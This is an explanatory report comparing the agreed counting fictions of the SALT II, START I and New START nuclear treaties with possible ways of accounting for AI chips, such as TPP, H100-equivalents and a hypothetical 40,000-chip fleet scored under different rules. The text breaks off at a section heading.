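# Agreed counting fictions in arms treaties and AI chip accounting: accuracy against verifiability

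## What a counting rule does, and how AI chips are measured

A B-52 bomber can carry up to 20 nuclear weapons. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until February 2026, the same aircraft counted as one warhead.

Both governments knew that the figure was wrong. Neither routinely keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so an inspector would have found none to count. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) says the parties therefore "needed to come up with an arbitrary number". An agreed fiction is a count like this one, which both parties know is inaccurate but accept because they can check it. Governments that wanted to limit the chips used to train and run AI systems would face a similar choice, because an outsider can identify a chip far more easily than measure how much computing its owner gets from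 it. No such limit exists, so the chip calculations below are illustrations.

A counting rule is the treaty provision that fixes how much each item adds to a party's total under a limit. Four things are easily confused. The limit is the ceiling, which in New START was 1,550 warheads. The item counted is the object that a satellite or an inspector looks for, such as a heavy bomber in service. The number attributed to the item is what it adds to the total, which is one for each bomber. The real capability is what the limit exists to restrain, which here is the nuclear weapons the bomber could deliver. A party can comply with the limit even when its real capability is very different from its counted total. Kristensen (2010), an analyst of nuclear forces, pointed out that a base with 22 nuclear-tasked B-52s would count as 22 weapons even if its bunkers held hundreds.

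Attribution means assigning a fixed number to an item regardless of what it actually carries. A discount is an attribution deliberately set below what the item can carry. A rule under-counts if its total is below the real quantity and over-counts if its total is above it. The error ratio is real capability divided by counted capability. For a single B-52 with a full load, it is 20. The ratio for a whole arsenal was much smaller, because New START counted the actual number of warheads on missiles. Kristensen applied the new rule to the forces of 2010 and found that some 2,100 American warheads would count as about 1,650 and some 2,600 Russian ones as about 1,740, which gives error ratios of roughly 1.3 and 1.5.

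These ratios depend on what one takes the real capability to be. Counting a bomber as one warhead severely understates what it could carry in a war but overstates what it carries on an ordinary day, which is nothing. The same difficulty arises with chips.

### Monitoring and verification

In these treaties, a ballistic missile is a rocket that sends its payload to a distant target, either from land (an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM) or from a submarine (a submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM). A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires the missile. A warhead is the nuclear explosive, which travels inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone-shaped shell that protects it from heat on the way down. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads and aim each separately. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft;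 New START counted those equipped for nuclear bombs or nuclear missiles.

Negotiators choose what to count based on what they can observe as well as what they fear. Satellites can detect a missile silo, but not the number of warheads on the missile inside. In *The START Proposal*, a paper for Congress on the arms reductions President Reagan had just proposed, Lowenthal (1982) said this was part of the reason earlier limits applied to launchers rather than to missiles or warheads.

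Lowenthal also distinguished monitoring from verification, terms that newspapers use interchangeably. Monitoring is collecting data, while verification is assessing those data and deciding how significant they are and what response they need. Suppose a satellite photographs twelve silos at a site where the other side has declared ten. Taking the photograph is monitoring. Verification involves deciding whether the extra two are a violation, a training site or a misreading, and whether to protest. Governments may reach different decisions from the same picture.

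Some of the data come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors that work without entering the other's territory. Article X of New START obliged each party not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to conceal forces from them in ways that impeded verification. The parties also exchanged declarations and, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), could each carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. A counting rule determines how much of this monitoring a limit needs. Inspectors could apply the bomber rule by counting aircraft, whereas a rule that counted the bombs themselves would have required access to the bunkers.

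Specialists of Lowenthal's time avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an absolute capability that nobody could attain. They asked whether verification was adequate, and graded their confidence from high to very low. Some cheating could always escape notice, so the useful question was whether a violation big enough to matter could go undetected. Some analysts argued that both arsenals were so large that any undetected cheating would be too small to upset the balance. Lowenthal accepted the logic but noted that it weakens as the permitted forces shrink, because fewer hidden weapons would then be enough to make a difference.

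Writers on AI often use "verification" for both monitoring and judging compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules. The older distinction is worth keeping for chips. Inspectors who visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, as the paper suggests, are monitoring, and someone still has to judge whether a missing rack breaks the agreement. The paper also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

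Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification differently, into checking that the declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A counting rule, however strict or generous its attributions, helps only with chips that a party has declared or that the other side has found.

### From operations to H100-equivalents

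An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of a neural network's computation. The best known are graphics processors, or GPUs, and Nvidia's H100 has become a common standard of comparison. A frontier developer needs thousands of these chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

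A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the total needed to train a model, while FLOP per second measures a rate, such as the speed of a chip. Writers often confuse the two because "FLOPS" can stand for either.

Speed alone does not settle a chip's score, since a chip can work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. US export controls deal with this through Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation:

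TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Under the regulation, a chip's score is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The formula includes the 2 because each step consists of one multiplication and one addition. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its score is the highest product.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives headline rates for 8-bit and 16-bit work that assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. Sparsity doubles the advertised speed, but the regulation disregards it, so the headline rates have to be halved. The calculation below is for the SXM version, which goes into large training servers.

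| Number format | Data-sheet rate (trillions per second) | Rate without sparsity | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800. The top two rows give the same TPP because halving the length of the numbers doubles the rate, so the product of the two stays the same. If the score were the rate alone, a manufacturer could double it by quoting the speed for numbers half as long.

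An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to the rated performance of one H100. A chip's value in this unit is its TPP divided by the H100's. Nvidia's older A100 has a 16-bit rate of 312 trillion operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 4,992 and it counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which would permit a group of 50 A100s by this conversion. A treaty using this unit would need to specify which version of the H100 it means to avoid disputes. Nvidia also sold an H100 on a plug-in card, with a 16-bit rate of about 756 trillion and a TPP only about three quarters of the SXM version's.

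### Why the rating is not the work done

TPP is calculated as if a chip's arithmetic units were always busy. In practice they are idle much of the time, often because of limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers reach them from the chip's memory. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so to reach its peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second, the chip must perform about 295 operations per byte. A language model writing an answer for one user, with its parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, performs only about one operation per byte, so the chip runs at well under 1% of its peak. Operators raise this figure by serving many users together, so that each parameter read from memory is used in more operations. Two chips with the same TPP but different memory can therefore differ widely in how useful they are for running a model.

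The links between chips matter most in training, when thousands of chips must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each has computed for the model. Scher and Thiergart would use this dependence as a means of control. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside, which can carry a model's text but is too slow for gradients. Such a group could serve users efficiently but would be of little use in a large distributed training run. Slowing the outside connection would not change the group's combined TPP.

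Software accounts for much of the rest. Engineers can get more work from the same hardware by arranging calculations so that fewer units sit idle. Utilization is the fraction of peak performance they achieve. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization when they estimate the cost of training runs, and they put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s working on 16-bit numbers would perform that many operations in about 47 days at their full rating and about 94 days at half that rating, but a chip count would be the same in both cases.

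To count useful work instead, an outsider would have to know what a cluster was running and how well. Baker and colleagues list one part of this, estimating the best utilization a given workload could reach on a given cluster, as an unsolved research problem in verification. A peak rating, by contrast, follows from the chip's design. Once inspectors have identified the chip model, they can look up its score in a list, much as New START's inspectors could take a bomber's warhead number from the treaty.

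A chip count based on TPP would therefore also be an agreed fiction, though its errors would differ from those of the bomber rule. A peak rating almost always overstates the number of operations a chip performs. When chips are compared by their H100-equivalents, the figure may understate the useful work done by a chip with a modest TPP and very fast memory, and overstate the work done by one with a high TPP and poor software.

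### What exists in December 2026

No treaty counts AI chips. So far there are only published proposals. Scher and colleagues give the full text of an example agreement led by the United States and China, but say the political will for it does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, and caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under stress.

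TPP comes from export controls that the United States imposes unilaterally, restricting sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. The controls give regulators a working method for scoring chips, but they are not a precedent for a mutual limit. They do not cap what American companies may own, and no other government has agreed to use the score to measure its own holdings.

There is no current model in nuclear arms control either. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, and its data declarations ended with it (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

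On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed the arrangement the next day but called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), his aims were to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command of the technology, and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The reported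 aims did not include a limit on the chips that either country may hold.

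## How SALT II, START I and New START counted warheads they could not see

Nobody can tell from outside a closed silo how many warheads the missile inside carries. American, Soviet and later Russian negotiators tried several ways to deal with this. SALT II, signed in 1979, classified launchers by type and set no overall ceiling on warheads. START I, signed in 1991, counted every missile of a type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads and did much the same for bombers. New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual number of warheads on each missile and kept a fixed number for bombers.

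### SALT II: all launchers of a type

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), known as SALT II, never entered into force, but later negotiators built on its counting rule. It allowed each side a combined total of 1,320 bombers with long-range cruise missiles and launchers of MIRVed missiles. No more than 1,200 of these could be missile launchers, and no more than 820 could be launchers of land-based missiles. To apply these limits, each government had to know which of the other's silos held MIRVed missiles.

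The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had all flown both with a single warhead and with several, and satellites could not see which version was in a silo. Flight tests were easier to observe. The bus, the part of the missile that carries the re-entry vehicles, releases them one after another towards separate targets, and American sensors could track this even when the missile stayed over Soviet territory. According to Lowenthal, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Senate in 1979 that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them to build a record.

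The rule therefore used tests to classify silos. If a party had developed and tested one launcher for MIRVed missiles, "all launchers of that type shall be considered" MIRV launchers, except those at test and training sites. A missile type counted as MIRVed once it had flown with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if it had also flown with one. American negotiators, who had long urged the principle, called it "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". It is a type rule, which counts every item of a type as having the capability that any one of them has shown. Each side could apply the rule with national technical means alone, by watching tests and identifying silos from their design.

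The hardest case was a pair of missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. They had 180 launchers between them, all of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but there was no hard evidence of how many held each. Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Secretary of State Kissinger in a secret 1976 memorandum, *SALT MIRV Verification*, that Soviet negotiators would count all SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers but wanted these two fields treated as a special case. He added that, according to the Soviets, more of the 180 launchers held missiles without MIRVs than with them.

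The Soviet side later gave up the exception. An understanding attached to the treaty names the two fields and includes all their launchers in the MIRV totals. The type rule already covered those launchers, so the negotiators presumably wanted to rule out any later argument.

If the Soviet account was right and the mix had not changed by 1979, fewer than 90 of the 180 launchers held MIRVed missiles, and the error ratio at the two fields was below 0.5. The 180 launchers took up 22% of the Soviet allowance of 820. Because they already counted in full, the Soviet Union could replace the remaining SS-11s with SS-19s without adding to its total. The count reflected how many MIRVed missiles the silos could hold rather than how many they held.

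The parties also tried to prevent similar cases. Any launcher they built or substantially altered after the treaty came into force had to have externally visible features that showed whether it was for MIRVed missiles. A related requirement applied to aircraft. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and undertook to give them "functionally related observable differences", visible features indicating that they could not perform a bomber's mission.

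Under these rules, a Minuteman III, an American land-based missile with three warheads, counted as one, and so did an SS-18 with ten. SALT II limited warheads only indirectly, by forbidding either side to put more on an existing type of land-based missile than that type had carried in a test by May 1979. The maximum was seven for Minuteman III, four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. Later tests could not include more releases than this, real or simulated. Although the maximum for Minuteman III was seven, the United States had never deployed it with more than three warheads and promised in the treaty not to do so.

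In 1982 the gap between three and seven began to matter, because President Reagan proposed to limit the warheads themselves. His plan allowed 5,000 on ballistic missiles, of which no more than 2,500 could be on land-based ones. Lowenthal calculated what would happen if negotiators counted each missile at its tested maximum:

- real load of the Minuteman III force: 550 missiles × 3 warheads = 1,650
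- counted load: 550 missiles × 7 warheads = 3,850

The error ratio would have been 0.43. All 550 missiles would fit under the ceiling of 2,500 if each carried three warheads, but only 357 would if each carried seven. The same method raised the count for the Poseidon submarine missile from around 3,000 to 4,480, and for the SS-18 from 2,108 to 4,312. Even the tested maximum was open to dispute. Lowenthal used 14 warheads for the SS-18 instead of the ten listed in SALT II, because the missile had reportedly gone through the motions of releasing that many.

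Lowenthal thought such a strict count could be dangerous as well as wasteful. Both sides would have had to scrap many launchers, leaving an attacker with fewer targets and making a first strike look more promising. The alternative was to inspect missiles in their silos comprehensively and repeatedly, but he expected the Soviet Union, and perhaps the United States, to refuse.

### START I: a fixed number for each type

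START I came into force in 1994. The parties completed its reductions in 2001 and it expired in 2009, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022). It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. Nobody counted the warheads, however. As the Congressional Research Service explains, each party counted the other's launchers, assumed that each one held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads listed for that type in an agreed database:

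counted warheads = launchers of a type × warheads attributed to that type, added up over all types

Article III of the State Department's text of the *START Treaty* contains both assumptions. Each deployed launcher "shall be considered to contain" one missile, and the database sets the number of warheads attributed to each existing missile type. This was usually the highest number the type had carried in a test, but the negotiators could agree on a different one. The Trident D-5, the main American submarine missile, counted as eight warheads.

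For new types of missile, the warhead count came from tests. Because a party could test a large missile with two warheads and later load it with more, the treaty also set a minimum count based on throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile can lift. For most new missiles, negotiators would take 40% of the throw-weight, divide it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle flown on the missile, and round down. If a new missile could lift 2,100 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighed 200 kilograms, 40% of the throw-weight would be 840 kilograms, enough for 4.2 re-entry vehicles. The missile would therefore count as carrying at least four warheads, even if it had only ever flown with two.

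The treaty also banned each side from testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than its attributed number. So that the other side could monitor its tests, each side had to broadcast its telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight, without encryption or jamming. Inspectors could visit missile bases and check that a missile carried no more than its attributed number. If they found five warheads on a Trident listed at eight, there was no violation, and the missile still counted as eight.

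A party that wanted credit for the missing three had to use a procedure called downloading: removing warheads from a type of missile and lowering its attributed number to match. The negotiators attached conditions that made the change easier to monitor. Land-based missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share a base. If more than two warheads came off a missile, its owner generally had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. Each side could take at most 1,250 warheads off its total in this way, and any more that it removed still counted.

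Bombers followed a different principle. The table gives the numbers from the treaty alongside what the aircraft could carry.

| Bomber | Counted as | Could carry | Highest error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 150) | 10 | up to 20 | 2 |
| Soviet, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 180) | 8 | up to 16 | 2 |
| Either side, with other nuclear weapons | 1 | 16 or more | 16 or more |

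The United States had pressed for these discounted attributions, arguing that bombers are slow, recallable and exposed to air defences. Above the thresholds of 150 and 180, each cruise-missile bomber counted as the largest number of missiles that any aircraft of its type and variant was equipped to carry. The treaty also limited the error on these aircraft by banning the United States from equipping a bomber for more than 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles and the Soviet Union from equipping one for more than 16. It required bombers in different categories to look different and have separate bases, so that inspectors could tell an aircraft counted as ten warheads from one counted as a single warhead.

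### Empty and converted launchers

The assumption that every launcher was full also caused errors. Satellite images can show that a silo exists or has been destroyed, but they cannot easily show whether an intact silo is empty. Under START I, a launcher therefore counted until its owner eliminated it by an agreed method. For a silo, this meant excavating it to a depth of at least eight metres or blowing it up to a depth of at least six. If the owner only removed the missile, the silo still counted as a launcher, and the missing missile still counted with all its attributed warheads.

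By 2010 the United States had many launchers in this position. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst, found 308 "phantom" delivery systems in the American figures (*Prague Treaty Cuts Are Modest, Real*, Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

| Still counted under START I | Number | Condition in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | 100 | Empty |
| Submarine missile tubes | 96 | On four submarines converted to carry conventional cruise missiles |
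| B-1 bombers | 47 | Assigned to conventional missions |
| B-52 bombers | 65 | In long-term storage |

The official count was 1,189 missiles and bombers. Without the phantoms it was 881, which gives an error ratio of 0.74.

The four groups were not equally harmless. Half of the silos had held Peacekeeper missiles until 2005 and the other half Minuteman IIIs until 2008, and Lewis describes them as unusable. They remained because local people objected to explosive demolition and excavation was much more expensive. The tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles. The B-1s had stopped carrying nuclear weapons, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the United States had never altered them to prevent it. For these aircraft, the count recorded a capability that the United States might have restored.

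The same assumption had odd results for stored missiles. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, describes identical submarine missiles lying side by side in bunkers, some "deployed" and others "non-deployed". When a submarine's tubes were empty, the treaty counted the missiles taken out of them as if they were still on board, so the number of "deployed" missiles in the bunkers depended on the number of tubes at sea or in dock.

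### New START: actual loads on missiles

New START dropped both assumptions for missiles. A launcher counted as deployed only if it contained a missile. Empty launchers were classed as "non-deployed", but both kinds counted toward a limit of 800 launchers and bombers per side. Eliminating a silo also became cheaper, because a party could now do it by filling the silo with gravel. The United States could convert its B-1 bombers and remove them from the count. Lewis estimated that the new definitions would cut the American total from 1,189 to 881 with hardly any change in the forces.

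For warheads, Article III replaced the attributed number with "the number of reentry vehicles emplaced on deployed ICBMs and on deployed SLBMs". Each party declared its own total and updated it every six months. Inspectors checked the declarations by sampling, which they could do in ten of the 18 inspections allowed each year. When they arrived at a base, they received a list of the number of warheads on every missile there. They chose a missile at random only after receiving the list, then compared its load with the listed number.

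The host could not know in advance which missile inspectors would pick, so any extra warheads risked discovery, though widespread cheating was more likely to be exposed than a few overloaded missiles. If one missile in ten carried more than its declared load, and each of ten inspections in a year picked a missile at random from the whole force, the chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 10%. Inspectors actually had to choose a base first, so the real odds depended on where the extra warheads were.

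Pifer (2010), in *New START*, explains that the change suited the United States because the Navy loaded different numbers of warheads on different Tridents. Most or all carried fewer than eight, so a type rule would have over-counted the whole force. With inspections, American officials also no longer needed telemetry to work out how many warheads a missile might carry, and the treaty required each side to leave it unencrypted on no more than five tests a year.

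Even for missiles, New START kept a small fiction by counting every warhead on a ballistic missile as nuclear, including any conventional ones a party might deploy. Inspectors could count the objects on the front of a missile without examining their contents. Pifer points out that telling the two kinds apart would have required far more intrusive inspections, and the United States had no firm plans to put conventional warheads on these missiles anyway.

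This method would not work for bombers, so the parties kept a fixed number for them. A missile on alert has its warheads mounted, but a bomber's nuclear weapons are normally in storage, so every bomber would have added zero to the total. To count the stored weapons instead, the parties would have had to agree which bombs belonged to which aircraft, and many of those aircraft spent most of their time on conventional duties.

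The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define them or set a rule for counting them. The United States included bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia left its own out because they were not on the aircraft. Both governments could therefore report totals under the same ceiling that measured different things. New START's figure of one warhead per bomber was arbitrary, but it applied to both sides.

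New START's count was inaccurate mostly because of its bomber rule, but counting only the warheads actually loaded on missiles also left out how many more they could carry. Pifer expected the United States to meet the new limit mainly by taking warheads off missiles and storing many of them, and he estimated that it could return to more than 3,000 deployed warheads within months. START I counted a half-empty Trident as carrying eight warheads, which overstated its load but was a better guide to what it might carry after a crisis.

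### After February 2026

The actual-load rule stayed in legal force long after the two sides lost their means of checking it. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the limits, according to WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*. Satellites could still count silos and submarines, but for nearly six years neither side could send anyone to check the warheads.

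The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. That week the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks quickly. By December there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

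The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and it promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It set no timetable, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no plans for arms control talks. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to freeze their forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers while they negotiate. Without inspections, each government would have to take the others' promise not to add warheads largely on trust.

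### Counted and real totals

The table lists the counting errors of the three treaties. Ratios above 1 are under-counts and ratios below 1 are over-counts. The Minuteman III row is Lowenthal's hypothetical calculation, which no treaty applied. The New START rows use Kristensen's estimates of 2010 forces.

| Rule and force | Counted | Real | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II: MIRV launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk | 180 | fewer than 90, by the Soviet account | below 0.5 |
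| Tested maximum: warheads on Minuteman III, 1982 | 3,850 | 1,650 | 0.43 |
| START I: planned US warheads | 6,500 | 9,500 | 1.5 |
| START I: US warheads, July 2009 | over 5,900 | about 2,200 | 0.37 |
| START I: Russian warheads, July 2009 | almost 3,900 | 2,600 to 2,700 | 0.7 |
| START I: US missiles and bombers, 2010 | 1,189 | 881 | 0.74 |
| New START: US warheads, 2010 forces | about 1,650 | about 2,100 | 1.3 |
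| New START: Russian warheads, 2010 forces | about 1,740 | about 2,600 | 1.5 |

START I at first undercounted US warheads and later overcounted them. In a statement that Lewis quotes, General Colin Powell told Congress that the country was moving to "6,500 accountable warheads which will result in 9,500 actual warheads", an undercount of 3,000. By July 2009, on Pifer's figures, the treaty counted some 3,700 warheads that were not deployed.

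START I's counting rules made opposite errors on missiles and bombers. No missile could carry more warheads than the number attributed to it, so the rules either counted it correctly or over-counted it. A bomber could usually carry more weapons than its attributed number, so the rules under-counted what it could deliver. Whether a country's total was too high or too low depended on how fully its missiles were loaded and how many bombers it had.

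When Powell spoke, the bombers' effect on the count outweighed the missiles'. The bomber discount alone can produce a gap as large as the one he cited. The first 150 American cruise-missile bombers would count as 1,500 warheads but could carry 3,000. Another 100 bombers with 16 bombs each would count as 100 warheads but carry 1,600. Together these aircraft would leave 3,000 warheads uncounted, although the actual plan may have had a different mix of bombers.

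By 2009 the United States had taken far more warheads off its missiles than the downloading rules recognised. Its 14 Trident submarines had 24 tubes each, and at eight warheads per missile they counted as 14 × 24 × 8 = 2,688 warheads, more than all the strategic warheads the country had deployed. Empty silos and converted submarines added to the over-count. The under-count on bombers had earlier more than offset the errors on missiles, but it shrank as the bomber force did.

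The reversal remains even after allowing for a change in what "real" means. Powell's total evidently included full bomber loads, while the 2009 figure covers only deployed warheads. Lewis lists 95 B-2s and B-52s still in service in 2010. Even if each could carry 20 weapons, and none of those were already in the total of 2,200, the real figure would rise to 4,100, still well short of the 5,900 that START I counted.

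In 2009 the type rule over-counted Russia's warheads by much less, about 1,200. It therefore made the American force look about one and a half times the size of the Russian one, although the United States had fewer warheads deployed.

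## Counting one AI chip fleet under four different rules

Suppose a company declares 40,000 AI chips under an agreement: 10,000 Nvidia H100s, 20,000 Nvidia H20s and 10,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs. Nvidia designed the H20, a version of the H100 with much slower arithmetic, to comply with US export rules. The 910C is Huawei's competing chip. The fleet, the agreement and all totals below are hypothetical.

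Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an agreement on computing power has to specify which chip types it tracks and can state its threshold in several different units. Four rules are possible here, starting with the least intrusive:

- a chip count, in which every chip counts as one
- a TPP count, in which each model counts at its rated Total Processing Performance
- a combined score, which adds memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips
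- a tested score, which inspectors set by running agreed tasks on a sample of chips

### The ratings

| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | TPP | TPP relative to H100 | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
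| 910C | about 1,504 | about 12,032 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | 800 (assumed) |

A 2025 paper on export controls by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives the H20's arithmetic rates and link speed. It lists 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 148 trillion 16-bit ones. Either rate gives a TPP of 2,368, which is 15% of the H100's. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives the memory figures for both Nvidia chips.

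The 910C's rating has to be worked out. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, report how fast the chip processes tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. They also divide that speed by the chip's peak rate, so one can recover the peak rate from the two figures:

- peak rate: 5,655 tokens per second ÷ 3.76 tokens per second per trillion operations ≈ 1,504 trillion operations per second
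- TPP: 1,504 × 8 = 12,032
- relative to the H100: 12,032 ÷ 15,832 = 0.76

An American estimate is consistent with this, though it may rest on the same Huawei ratings. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses TPP to convert two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output into equivalents of the H200, a chip with the same TPP as the H100. One forecast was 300,000 910Cs, and the other was 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of a newer chip that CNAS treats as comparable to an H100. The average was 390,000 H200-equivalents, which implies that each 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H200.

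*AMLA* (2025) and *SMC-AI* (2026), two papers on programming Huawei's chips, give the 910C's memory bandwidth as 3.2 terabytes per second. The link speed is an assumption, and Huawei would have to declare it under a real agreement.

### Every chip counts as one

Under a chip count, the fleet's total is 40,000. Inspectors have to see the hardware and distinguish AI chips from other processors. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The owner discloses how many chips it has and where they are, but it can withhold which models they are, how they are connected and what they are used for.

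The other side therefore learns very little about capability. Forty thousand of Nvidia's later B200s would give the same total, although each has more than twice the H100's 8-bit processing rate and memory bandwidth, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026).

Even this rule needs a definition of "one chip". A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package is the housing that joins one or more dies to their memory. The H100 has one processor die. The 910C has two, as *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) confirms, so Huawei's largest system at the time held 384 packages containing 768 dies. The imaginary fleet has 40,000 packages and 50,000 dies. Huawei's share is 25% by package and 40% by die.

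Nvidia has counted GPUs both by package and by die. Its GB200 NVL72 rack is named for its 72 GPUs, each of which is a package with two dies. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia would count dies starting with its next generation, Rubin, and presented a rack with 72 Rubin packages as the NVL144. In January 2026 Nvidia was calling that rack the NVL72. A treaty that used Nvidia's definition of a GPU would have doubled the rack's count and then halved it, with no change in the hardware.

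Dies and finished chips are also easy to confuse in estimates of Huawei's stock. IFP estimated that the two million or more dies Huawei bought through shell companies would make about one million 910Cs. CNAS uses the word "chips" for the parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for Huawei's earlier 910B. Someone who read IFP's dies as finished chips would credit Huawei with twice as many 910Cs.

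Counting dies instead of packages would improve some comparisons. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China* describes a planned chip with one die and half the specifications of the two-die B300. The two chips count the same by package, but the B300 counts twice as much by die. Counting dies would not separate the H20 from the H100, because each has one die.

### Each model counts at its rated TPP

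A TPP count needs a list of chip models with a score for each, which inspectors multiply by the number of chips they find:

- 10,000 H100s × 1.00 = 10,000
- 20,000 H20s × 0.15 = 3,000
- 10,000 910Cs × 0.76 = 7,600
- total = 20,600 H100-equivalents

Inspectors now have to identify each model. They could read labels and open a sample of servers, but they would need the exact version, because "H100" covers several products, including the server version in the table, the slower plug-in card and the H100 NVL. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives the NVL's peak as 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP 13,360. That is 0.84 of the server version's TPP, though the NVL's memory bandwidth is 16% higher. If inspectors mistook 10,000 NVLs for the server version, they would over-count the fleet by the equivalent of 1,600 server-version chips.

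The owner has to disclose which chip models it bought and how many of each, and competitors may learn something about its plans from that. What it runs on the chips stays private.

TPP also omits memory. As IFP explains in a later paper, the H100 and H200 have the same processor die, but the H200 runs models faster because it has more and better memory. Their TPP is identical, although the H200's memory bandwidth is 43% higher.

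The omission matters much more for the H20. IFP reports that the chip is 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a trained model). If so, its error ratio for that use is 1.2 ÷ 0.15 = 8. The fleet's 20,000 H20s would add 3,000 to the total but do the inference work of 24,000 H100s.

### How a slow chip can keep up with a fast one

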